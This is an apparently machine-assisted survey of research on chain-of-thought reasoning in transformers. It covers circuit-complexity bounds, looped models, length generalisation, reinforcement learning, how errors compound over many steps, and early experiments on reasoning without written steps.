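These constructions show that a chain of a certain length is enough, but a much shorter one might also work. Lower bounds on running time could rule that out. A computer can simulate the transformer, so a short chain gives a fast algorithm, and a problem with no fast algorithm has no short chain. But Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that hardly any proved time bounds for specific problems are strong enough for this argument. Researchers have instead proved bounds for simplified transformers.

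*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. To compute parity, which is whether a string of N bits contains an odd or even number of ones, such a network must write a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to N. Fixing a small share of the bits can draw the heads' attention to them, so that each vector in the network depends on at most c of the other bits, where c doesn't grow with N. If the network has L layers with H heads each and writes g tokens, fixing another c × H × L × g bits settles every token in the chain, including the answer. When g is small compared with N, most of the bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network gets some strings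 wrong.

The same method gives bounds for other problems, shown here up to constant factors.

| Problem | Shortest possible chain | Best known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N, writing the parity so far after each bit |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N, which gives the whole product |
| Median of N numbers | N | N, listing the lower half in order |
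| Whether a path leads from one point to another, with V points and E one-way links | E log V | E log V, searching outwards from the start |

Another result shows that, for every task that involves tracking a fixed set of states, a hard-attention transformer either can do the task in a single pass or needs a chain of reasoning steps whose length is proportional to the input's. The cup game requires such a chain, whether it has two cups or five. The proof does not depend on any conjecture about TC0 and NC1.

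Filler text does not help with parity. A hard-attention transformer that writes only dots before its answer needs more dots than any fixed power of N.

How much this implies about real models depends on how closely their attention resembles hard attention. Softmax attention approaches hard attention when one score is far above the rest, and Amiri and colleagues cite studies of trained models in which many heads concentrate on a few positions. But Kolaitis and Sengupta note that only softmax is in wide use, and a softmax head can also average over the whole text, which lets it count. Parity, multiplication and the median all belong to TC0, so a wide enough softmax transformer with logarithmic precision can in principle solve them without writing out any steps. The bounds in the table therefore do not apply to real models.

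They may still describe what training usually produces. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and gave them only every kth entry of the running parity. Training succeeded only up to about k = 3. It is an open question whether any kind of transformer can learn much shorter chains for these problems.

Tomlinson and colleagues used a different simplification, which limits how much information can reach each new token. Wherever one cuts the text in two, the part before the cut can contribute only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of individual tokens. They proved that chains must grow at least in proportion to the input for three problems: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers that add up with a given third number to a multiple of some m, and deciding whether a path connects two points. Parity is easy in this model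 because one summary bit can hold the parity so far.

The two simplifications give consistent results for paths, which makes that bound more credible, but conflicting results for parity. The bound on counting ones and zeros also looks too pessimistic for real transformers, because the small networks that Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson trained learned that task. When Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on all three problems, the length of its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input, and its performance dropped sharply when they set the token budget too low. These results show how GPT-5.2 solves the problems, but another transformer might need fewer tokens.

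Some problems need only short chains of reasoning even when the input is long. In pointer chasing, each entry in a table gives the location of the next entry to read. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the number of reasoning tokens needed grows with the number of look-ups, not with the size of the table. For example, finding where someone's mother was born takes two look-ups, whether the lists cover ten people or a million.

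### Written steps compared with loops

A looped transformer also gains serial steps, but by repeating a block of layers instead of writing text. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, compared the two methods by representing a computation as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries a result to the next operation. A chain of thought works through the nodes one at a time, so its length grows with the size of the graph. A looped model can process all the nodes at one level simultaneously, so the number of loops grows with the graph's depth. For example, combining 1,024 swaps in pairs takes 1,023 tokens with a chain of thought or ten loops with a looped model.

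The loops do more arithmetic than the chain. Ten loops over 1,024 positions make 10,240 updates, while the chain makes one update per token after a single pass over the swaps. In their follow-up, *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), Xu and Sato argue that one loop still takes about as long as one token. Writing a token requires little arithmetic, but the hardware must fetch stored results for the whole text from memory and is partly idle while it waits.

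The follow-up also covers models that feed their final vector back in place of a token. A vector can hold thousands of times as many bits as a token, so it can carry many intermediate results at once. Xu and Sato proved that (log n)ᵏ rounds of vector feedback solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, as that many loops do. The same number of written tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, because a constant-depth circuit can compute each block of log n tokens, as in the argument about logarithmic chains.

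Loops therefore have the advantage on problems that take many operations but few sequential rounds. Xu and Sato's examples include solving linear equations, giving every worker a different suitable job, and checking whether a string follows a fixed grammar. All three need about (log n)² loops, or 400 for an input of a million symbols, and probably can't be solved with that few tokens. A chain of polynomial length can also solve them, so the advantage of loops is speed. That advantage disappears when no part of the computation can be done in parallel. For example, both methods seem to need about one round per squaring to square a number repeatedly modulo a prime, since each squaring uses the previous result.

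These theorems allow a different network for each input length and vectors that grow with the input. Related results suggest that these assumptions matter little for looped transformers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that looped transformers with blank tokens can compute much the same things regardless of the type of attention, the width of the vectors and the rules for varying the network with input length, as long as each position has enough memory to store its own index.

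Written text has the advantage when a task calls for random choices. A language model usually picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, so one prompt can lead to many different chains. Xu and Sato used this to compare the two methods on approximate counting. One example is the permanent from the previous section, which counts the ways to give each worker a different job. Computing it exactly seems intractable, but a randomised algorithm can estimate it efficiently to any desired accuracy, which no known deterministic algorithm can do. A chain of thought with random choices can carry out this randomised algorithm.

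Xu and Sato proved that sampled chains can estimate some quantities that looped models can't, provided that some efficient estimates require randomness. Many complexity theorists doubt that condition, because they expect every efficient randomised algorithm to have an efficient deterministic counterpart. Xu and Sato also compared a random method with a deterministic one, so a looped model given random bits might do just as well. A deterministic model can't produce varied samples, because it gives the same output every time for a given input.

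### What the theorems leave out

All the constructions show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this does not mean training will find them. The upper bounds apply to any model, regardless of how it was trained.

Chains of polynomial length can also be too long to use. To find a single cell in row n of the cellular automaton Rule 110, a model that records one cell per token must write about n² tokens. This fills a context window of 256,000 tokens after about 500 rows. A larger window would raise this limit, but doubling the number of rows takes four times as many tokens.

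The theorems also assume that the model writes the right token every time. In the formal definition, it always picks its highest-scoring token, and the construction guarantees that this token is correct, which real models can't guarantee. The proofs show that written steps remove the limit on how many serial steps a transformer can express, but they don't include an error rate, so they can't be used to predict how often a real chain of a given length will be right.

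## Whether models learn procedures that work on longer problems

Training may fail to produce a procedure that a transformer's weights could express. The trained model may have no working procedure, even for problems as short as the training examples, or it may have one that works on those examples but fails on longer problems. Length generalisation means success on problems longer than any seen in training.

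A procedure can fail on longer problems because examples of up to n steps don't determine what should happen at step n + 1. Suppose a model learns the five-cup game from written solutions of up to 20 swaps. One procedure that fits every example finds the next swap in the list and applies it to the latest arrangement. Another does the same but relies on a separately learned marker for each line number from 1 to 20, so it has no learned marker to use on line 21. Both fit the training examples perfectly, so the examples alone give no reason to prefer the first.

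### Why training can fail to find any procedure

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to slightly reduce the error. It needs partial success to build on, so some small part of the input has to carry information about the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how widely this information is spread across the input, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with counts of how often each token occurs, give useful information about the answer. Information is useful if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows.

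In the cycle task, the input lists the links between 2n points. The points form either one ring of 2n or two separate rings of n, and the model must decide whether two marked points are in the same ring. It takes n links to close the smaller ring, so any n − 1 links look statistically the same in both cases, and the globality degree is therefore at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task when n was 7 or more, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples each.

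Parity shows why a high degree blocks learning. Suppose the answer is the parity of 25 particular bits out of 50, and the model has to learn which 25 from examples. A network that had found 24 of them would still do no better than guessing, so gradient descent gets no signal that it is close. There are about 126 trillion possible sets of 25 bits to search.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer, starting from random weights, can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They proved the "only if" part for a version of the cycle task with either one large ring or three smaller ones. The "if" part looks less secure. The parity of all the bits in a string has a low degree, because the number of ones determines it, yet Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on this task that could not fit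 even the training examples.

Letting a model write intermediate text doesn't remove the barrier by itself, because the same proof still applies if the model gets feedback only on its final answer. Training on useful intermediate steps helps. If the model writes the running parity after each relevant bit, every new token depends on only two earlier ones. If it lists the points it passes as it goes round a ring, the degree falls from at least n to 3. Transformers trained on these steps learned both tasks easily.

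### Taking more steps than in training

A model can learn a step-by-step procedure and still fail when a problem requires more steps. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on 24-point cycle tasks in which the walk took 6 steps, then tested it on 24-point tasks in which the walk took 12. The model was perfect on the training version but failed the test. The test inputs were no longer than the training inputs, so the model's procedure depended on the number of steps it had to write.

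With the inductive scratchpad, a model writing a step can attend to the question and the previous step but not to anything between them. The software also renumbers the positions so that the previous step always appears to come right after the question, which makes step 12 look just like step 2. Each step still depends on only a few tokens, so the globality degree stays low. The model could complete the longer walks with this scratchpad.

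The gains on other tasks were smaller. Models trained on parity with up to 30 bits reached 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random seed, and models trained on 10-digit addition reached 18 digits. With a second method, models trained on 4 digits reached 26, but the method needed random tokens in the input. The scratchpad hides old steps, but the question still gets longer, and the model has to find the right digit in it.

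*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* uses a related method, in which the model periodically replaces its reasoning so far with a summary. In experiments on Sudoku, each segment of reasoning stayed about as long as in training, while the total length grew by orders of magnitude. This is much easier than length generalisation because the model never has to handle an unusually long text.

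### A TC0 ceiling on chains that generalise

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked which problems a model can learn to solve by chain of thought from short examples and still solve when they are longer. In their definition, a learner sees every combination of prompt and partial working that totals at most n tokens, and picks a transformer that predicts the next token correctly for all of them. A problem is length-generalisably learnable if there is a way of writing out the working that lets the chosen transformer also predict correctly on texts of up to some greater length f(n), such as 2n, once n is large enough.

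The learner is idealised. It selects only from transformers of limited precision that treat positions in much the same way throughout the text, and it favours simple ones. Earlier work showed that such a learner can extend any procedure written in C-RASP to longer inputs. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, compare the counts and look back a fixed distance.

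Kraus and colleagues proved that chains of thought of this kind can solve only problems in TC0, however long they are. The reason is that everything the chain uses from the prompt passes through a fixed number of counts, plus the last few tokens. For a prompt of N tokens, each count takes about log₂ N bits, so the whole summary takes c log₂ N bits for some constant c. As in the proof for a single pass, a lookup table for that many bits has polynomial size, so a TC0 circuit can compute the counts and look up the final answer. The table replaces the entire chain. (Nobody has to be able to compute the table efficiently, so this version of TC0 drops the requirement of a simple procedure for constructing the circuits.)

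The five-cup game has ten possible swaps, so a list of 1,000 swaps holds about 3,300 bits. A count up to 1,000 takes 10 bits, so a program with 20 such counts passes on 200 bits. With 2,000 swaps, the list holds about 6,600 bits, but the counts hold only 220. So the counts cannot preserve the full order of the swaps, which the chain depends on.

This is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem that polynomially many written steps are enough for every problem in P. Their construction needs numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text, and the idealised learner does not search over such weights. A transformer can therefore express a solution to the five-cup game for every length, but this learner will not find one if TC0 and NC1 differ.

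The theorem gives no maximum number of steps. It guarantees failure only at some test length f(n), which could be far more than 2n, and only for infinitely many values of n, not necessarily all. It also assumes a fixed vocabulary.

### Signposts and logged changes

Kraus and colleagues attribute the failure to difficulty with copying from a text that repeats itself and with finding the latest of many entries about the same thing. They propose a remedy for each. To make copying reliable, they put a unique label, or signpost, beside every item in the input and repeat the labels in the working, so that attention can find swap 37 by matching its label. The vocabulary then has to grow with the length of the longest input, so one of the theorem's assumptions no longer holds.

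The model logs changes instead of current values so that it doesn't have to search for the latest entry. Suppose a box starts with an apple, and the log records the changes as apple to book, book to apple, apple to cat. Counting the starting value as an arrival, the apple has arrived twice and left twice, the book has arrived once and left once, and the cat has arrived once and not left. The model can therefore work out that the box holds the cat just by counting. Kraus and colleagues proved that with both devices the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, writing about four tokens per machine step.

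Kraus and colleagues also trained transformers with 25 million weights on up to 30 swaps of five objects and tested them on up to 60. Signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and logging changes improved the results further. For parity, models that wrote a token only when the parity changed generalised well to twice the training length, while models that wrote one after every bit did not. These results somewhat overstate typical performance, because they come from the best three runs among seven random seeds and three training settings, chosen partly for their performance on longer problems. When the models were trained on up to 50 swaps, only one run generalised, which the researchers suspect was due to too little training.

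The remedy may also help models with ordinary pretraining. Using plain numbers as signposts generally improved the accuracy of three open models, the largest of them Llama 3.3 70B, on problems of 10 to 30 steps. A real model has a finite context window, so it needs only a finite number of labels. It is less clear what a log of changes would look like for problems with no obvious list of values to track.

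### Looped models trained on short chains

A looped transformer doesn't write out its steps, so it never has to search through them, but it can still fail on longer problems. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) trained small looped models from scratch on three yes-or-no tasks, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Task | Trained on | Results on longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a route joins two points | 1 to 5 links | 100% up to 8 links, chance at 10 |
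| Value of a nested true-or-false expression | 1 to 8 levels | Above 90% at 14 levels |
| Family relations in shuffled sentences | Chains of 2 to 5 | At least 66% at 6 and 7, near chance by 9 |

A typical puzzle in the family task states that Alice is the parent of Bob, adds other facts in random order, some of them irrelevant, and asks whether a proposed relation between two people is correct. With 12 loops, the model reached only 81.7% accuracy even on chains of 5. Running it for 16 to 20 loops did not fix the failures on longer chains, so too few serial steps cannot be the whole explanation. The route task is easier to extend to longer problems because the design already includes part of the procedure, letting information move only along links, one link per loop. Doubling the length of the model's vectors raised accuracy at 10 links from chance to 84%.

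That improvement disappeared when Chen also graded the model's answer after every loop, even when those grades had little weight. After one loop, information has travelled only one link, but these models already answered 65% to 70% of the 12-link questions correctly. They had probably learned to guess from clues such as how many links the starting point has. Training on intermediate steps helped Abbe and colleagues' models because they had to produce the next step, whereas Chen's models had to give the final answer before they could have computed it.

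### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own reasoning, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a task in which the model is given a point on one of two chains of arrows and must name the end of that chain. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the arrows one at a time if a fixed share of the training examples start near the end. The trained model also succeeds from starting points farther from the end than any in training. Without such examples, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chains, because an untrained model that starts far from the end wanders and is almost equally likely to finish at either chain's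 end.

The proof assumes that the model already has a slight preference for moving forwards. That preference and the easy examples provide the partial success that was missing from Abbe and colleagues' setting. The total length of the chains stays fixed, so the theorem covers longer walks but not longer inputs.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, gave similar results. The model had to solve systems of arithmetic equations at difficulty 15. It reached 52.9% accuracy after training only at that difficulty, 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mixture from 1 to 10, which included no problems as hard as the test. Easy examples also help outside reinforcement learning. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), a standard transformer could not learn to apply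 four functions in a row from four-function examples alone, but it could when training began with shorter examples.

Reinforcement learning can also make up for a shortage of long worked solutions. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers that could not compute the parity of 50 bits after learning to imitate a mix of solutions that included few long ones, but succeeded after reinforcement learning.

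Practising skills separately is often not enough to teach a model to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-weight model to update data structures such as lists and search trees. Practice on single insertions and deletions barely improved its performance on mixed sequences of them, while practice on sequences improved both. Models trained on sequences of 5 to 10 operations did better on sequences of up to 30 if they had learned by reinforcement rather than by imitating worked solutions, but accuracy still fell with length. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts achieved nothing unless earlier training had included two-part problems. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills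 it already has, so the need for this earlier training may depend on the task.

The gains seem to be largest on problems slightly longer than those used in training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of chained problems solved 69.4% of chains of three, compared with 40.3% for one trained on single problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) also found larger improvements for combinations close to the training length. A problem's shape also matters. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training also helped on games with more numbers, but the models remained weak on some deep, lopsided expressions.

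### What tools change

Models can extend what they learn to much longer problems when they can use an external memory. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state-space models, which keep a memory of fixed size instead of attending to the whole text. Such a model cannot reliably produce ever longer answers by itself, because its memory has only a fixed number of possible states. They proved that a model that can read and write an external memory as often as it likes can, with suitable training data, learn any computable task that requires ever longer answers, and perform it at every length. Using the external memory only once is not enough, because the result still has to fit into the fixed memory.

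In these experiments, the tool was a pointer that the model could move one token at a time to read the text. Mamba, a state-space model, learned addition from numbers of up to 5 digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers with the same tool and training failed to extrapolate. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the best Mamba run learned from puzzles with up to 8 discs and solved 49% of those with 12. Going from 8 discs to 12 increases the number of moves from 255 to 4,095.

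The training data for these tasks showed the correct algorithm step by step, so the models did not have to discover it. In a more realistic test, Malach and colleagues trained Mamba and a transformer of similar size to imitate a coding agent that repaired programs of up to 16 files. The transformer did better on small programs, but Mamba kept more of its accuracy on programs larger than any in training.

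An agent that can write and run code may not need length generalisation, because its chain of reasoning does not have to grow with the problem.

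## How small errors add up over many steps

A model that has learned a procedure for problems of any length can still slip on a single step. In the simplest account of how such slips add up, every step has the same probability e of a fatal error, meaning one that makes the final answer wrong, and the steps are independent. To finish n steps, the model has to avoid an error n times in a row, so

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

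Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which success has fallen to s:

n = ln s / ln(1 − e).

When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, and ln 0.5 is about −0.69, so the 50% point lies near 0.69/e.

| Error rate per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 90% |
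| 0.001% | 69,314 | 99% |

A model that is to succeed on 99% of 1,000-step tasks can therefore make only about one error in 100,000 steps.

Under the formula, raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% halves the error rate and so doubles the length of task the model can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that steady doublings in length require ever smaller gains in accuracy. To have a 50% chance of finishing tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, a model needs accuracy per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% respectively. Tests made up of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

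### LeCun's argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the formula to argue that autoregressive models, which generate each token from the tokens before it, are doomed on long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument as saying that each token has some chance of being wrong, so the probability that the whole output is correct shrinks exponentially as the output gets longer. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never is.

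The arithmetic is correct, but it implies no particular limit unless something keeps e from falling. By the same formula, a model that gets half of its 10,000-token solutions right has a fatal error rate of about 0.007% per token. Nothing in the argument rules out a better model reaching 0.0007%.

It also depends on the premises that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that the model never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues make similar assumptions to derive their formula, but only as an illustration.

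Independence matters less than it seems to. If one error is fatal, the probability of success is always

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ),

where hᵢ is the probability of an error at step i when all the earlier steps were right. This is simply the chain rule of probability. Errors may come in clusters after the first one, but by then the answer is already wrong. To get from this product to (1 − e)ⁿ, hᵢ has to have the same value at every step and on every task.

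### Errors at a few key tokens

Arbuzov and colleagues attack the premise that all tokens carry equal risk. They divide an output of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine. Their formula is

P(success) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_non, the error rate on ordinary tokens, is much lower than e_key and approaches zero as the text gets longer. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and experiments in which changing 5% to 10% of the tokens, if well chosen, was enough to flip a model's decision.

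How much this helps depends on how k grows. In the table below, each key token has a 1% error rate and the other tokens are never wrong.

| Number of key tokens | Success at 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 40% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| Square root of n | 73% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10 more for each tenfold increase in n | 74% | 67% | 55% |
| Always 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

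If key tokens are a fixed share of the text, success still falls exponentially, but about eleven times more slowly. LeCun's conclusion fails only if the number of key tokens (k) grows more slowly than the total number of tokens (n), as Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize. They describe their work as a synthesis of other results, and nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

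The chance of success can fall toward zero even when the error rate on ordinary tokens does too. For example, if the error rate at the ith token is 0.1/i, the sum of these rates over n tokens grows with the logarithm of n, so the chance of success still approaches zero, though very slowly.

The hypothesis seems plausible for an essay, in which a few decisions determine most of what follows. It is much less plausible for the five-cup game, because a model that writes the arrangement after each swap writes one key token per swap, so k grows in proportion to the length of the game. LeCun's formula fits tasks like this better, as long as n is the number of swaps rather than the number of tokens.

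### Repair

A language model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write that an earlier line was wrong and carry on from a corrected one. Suppose that a checker, which may be the model itself, catches and undoes a share c of the errors. A step is then fatal only if it contains an error and the checker misses it, so the surviving error rate is

e(1 − c).

With an error rate of e = 1% per step and c = 90% of errors caught, the rate of uncaught errors is 0.1% per step. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50% then rises from 69 to about 693, the same as if the model made a tenth as many errors and caught none.

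The formula assumes that the checker never spoils a correct step. If it wrongly changes one correct step in a thousand, the error rate after checking roughly doubles to 0.2%, and the chain length with a 50% chance of being fully correct drops to about 348 steps. A checker that raises false alarms may do harm when the reasoner is already very reliable, because it has few errors to catch and could spoil many correct steps.

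Further checks multiply the benefit only if they miss different errors. Suppose the instruction "swap 2 and 4" refers to positions in the row, but the model takes it to mean the cups that started in those positions. A checker that reads the instruction the same way will approve every step. Let a be the share of errors that the checker would always make too, and c the share it catches of the others. After m checks, the surviving rate is

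e × (a + (1 − a)(1 − c)ᵐ).

Each check shrinks only the second term, so the error rate never drops below e × a. The table shows the 50% point for e = 1% and c = 90%.

| Checks of each step | No shared errors | 5% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 69 |
| 1 | 693 | 478 |
| 2 | 6,931 | 1,165 |
| 3 | 69,314 | 1,360 |
| Any number | No limit | 1,386 |

When the reasoner and checker share 5% of their errors, a third check extends the chain by fewer than 200 steps. These shared errors set a minimum error rate, and lowering it requires a better reasoner or a checker that makes different mistakes. The same limit applies to voting among several attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues note that voting doesn't help when errors are perfectly correlated, as when a model lacks a fact and every attempt fails in the same way.

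A second model may make the same errors as the first. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested 12 models from several companies and found that they tended to fail on the same problems, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 between pairs of models. The correlation was still 0.73 after allowing for the length of the shortest solution. These figures suggest shared errors but don't measure them directly, because two models can fail on the same problem through different mistakes.

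A doctoral thesis with the same title, by Guo (2026), gives a more direct example. A 12-step chain with a 3% error rate per step goes wrong 31% of the time. If the model generates three candidates for each step and takes the majority answer, the chain should go wrong at most 3.2% of the time if the candidates' errors are independent. Guo reports 4.7% and attributes the difference to correlated errors. Majority voting therefore removed about 87% of the errors per step, compared with the 91% expected from independent candidates.

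Checking by running a program avoids many shared errors, because a program keeps an exact record of the row of cups. But if the model has misunderstood the task, the program it writes will contain the same misunderstanding.

### When the error rate changes with length

The per-step error rate may rise as a task goes on. It did in experiments by Sinha and colleagues, partly because of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (Galanti, 2026) also reports that models without tools become less accurate at the next step as the chain grows, and that most of this decline disappears when they can write, run and revise code.

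If the rate starts at e and rises by b with each step, the total risk over n steps is about en + bn²/2, and

P(success) ≈ exp(−en − bn²/2).

When a model's error rate rises with each step, lowering the starting rate helps less than it would if the rate were constant. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step. The chance of having made no errors then falls to 50% after about 54 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1%. Cutting the starting rate to 0.1% extends this only to about 108 steps, compared with 693 at a constant 0.1%. Extending it much further would require slowing the rise.

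The measured error rate per step can also fall over the course of a run even when each task's rate stays constant. Suppose half of a set of tasks have an error rate of 0.2% per step and the other half 5%. At the first step, the average is 2.6%. After 50 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining tasks is 0.6%. After 100 steps it is 0.2%, because nearly all the remaining tasks are easy. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the model was becoming more reliable or correcting its mistakes.

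One way to look for such effects is to compare the task lengths at which a model reaches different success rates. For tasks measured in hours instead of steps, the counterpart of the per-step error rate is the hazard rate, the probability of fatal failure per unit of task length, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, then

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32,

whatever the rate is. A model that succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.2 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes.

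A rising hazard rate raises the ratio above 0.32, reaching 0.57 if the rate starts at zero and grows in proportion to length. Mixed difficulty lowers the ratio. In the example with easy and hard tasks, success falls to 80% after about 9 steps and to 50% after about 47, a ratio of 0.2. The two effects can cancel, so a ratio of 0.32 in data from real agents would be consistent with a constant hazard rate but would not prove it.

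### A claimed horizon of 19 to 31 steps

Guo and colleagues go well beyond the claim that errors add up, arguing that the transformer architecture limits how many steps a model can perform reliably when it must track an exact state. They put this limit, which they call the "deterministic horizon", at 19 to 31 steps, depending on the model. Beyond it, accuracy is below 50%, and they argue that training can do little to raise it.

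In their main test, the model had to rearrange 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, and write out the row after every swap. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they fitted an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. At that rising rate, the model's success rate falls to 50% at 22 steps, as they observed, rather than at the 34 steps a constant 2% error rate would predict. On this puzzle and a set of software bugs, the four main models solved 24% to 42% of problems by reasoning alone, compared with 86% to 94% when they could call a program that searches for the solution.

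The formula behind the horizon multiplies the success probabilities of successive steps. Guo and colleagues justify this by assuming that steps are independent as long as all the earlier ones were right. By the chain rule, that assumption is unnecessary if a single error makes the whole attempt fail. But the formula also assumes that every puzzle of a given length carries the same risk and that models never recover from an error, and the paper's data give reason to doubt both.

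The correlation of 0.73 indicates that puzzles of equal length differ in difficulty, since otherwise models would not tend to fail on the same ones. Guo and colleagues take the correlation as evidence of a shared architectural limit, but puzzles that are harder for all models would produce it too. In that case the fitted curve averages over easy and hard puzzles and may not describe the error rate on any of them.

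The models' measured error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. If errors were permanent and a step counted as wrong whenever its row differed from the true one, the second rate would be 100%. Either the models usually recovered, or each row was checked only against the model's own previous row, in which case the rates don't indicate whether the model later went back and fixed the mistake.

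The case for an architectural limit is weaker still. Guo and colleagues derive a ceiling on how much information attention can carry, which they estimate at about 11,275 bits for GPT-4o. Their proof that training cannot help assumes that tasks beyond the horizon exceed this ceiling, but following 16 items through 50 steps takes only about 2,212 bits. In their conference slides, they say that capacity is not the binding constraint and label the limit on training as empirical. In the experiment behind that limit, they trained one model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 worked solutions. Accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points according to the paper and by 0.9 according to the slides. The small gain from this one modest round of training doesn't show that all training would achieve little.

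Guo's thesis reports the same range of 19 to 31 steps, but for a mostly different set of models and with a different definition of the horizon. The thesis uses the step at which the error rate of a single step reaches 50%, while the paper uses the point at which the success rate of the whole chain falls to 50%, which comes much earlier. If the line fitted to GPT-4o continued, its per-step error rate would reach 50% only at step 480. The thesis also gives a horizon of 27 to 29 steps for Llama 3 8B, while the paper gives about 20 for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

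Results from other tasks are evidence against a general horizon of 19 to 31 steps. The paper reports a horizon of 29 steps for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on the ordering puzzle. Sinha and colleagues found that R1 could carry out more than 100 steps of a task that involves looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The ordering puzzle is harder because the model must track the order of 16 items and choose the swaps. But a single uncorrected error would also make a running total wrong, so the 19 to 31 step range is better read as a measurement of particular models on particular tasks.

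## Experiments on reasoning without written steps

The proofs about a single forward pass leave open how many steps a trained model can take in one. Experimenters estimate this number by asking questions that need several steps and making the model answer immediately, with no chain of thought. Until 2026 most models did badly on such tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does far better, and researchers disagree about why.

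### Making a model answer at once

Testers first have to stop the model from writing anything before its answer. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), the testers told Astra that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and had to give the final answer as the first token of its reply. Reasoning models normally write their chain of thought in a separate part of the output, so they also checked how many reasoning tokens OpenAI's software reported. It reported none, including for one batch of 71,000 answers.

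Some models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, have no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested Gemini 3 Pro by writing the opening of its reply in advance and marking an answer wrong if the service returned any reasoning with it. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would make its scores too high.

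A model that answers in one token has only one forward pass to compute the answer. A longer answer takes more passes, but a surname or the name of an element still leaves no room to write intermediate results. Tests in which the model writes code are less strict about excluding written steps, because early lines of a program can record results that later lines use.

The questions must also require several steps. In a multi-hop question, each hop is a look-up that depends on the result of the previous one. In one of Greenblatt's examples, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. It must recall that Tesla died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon.

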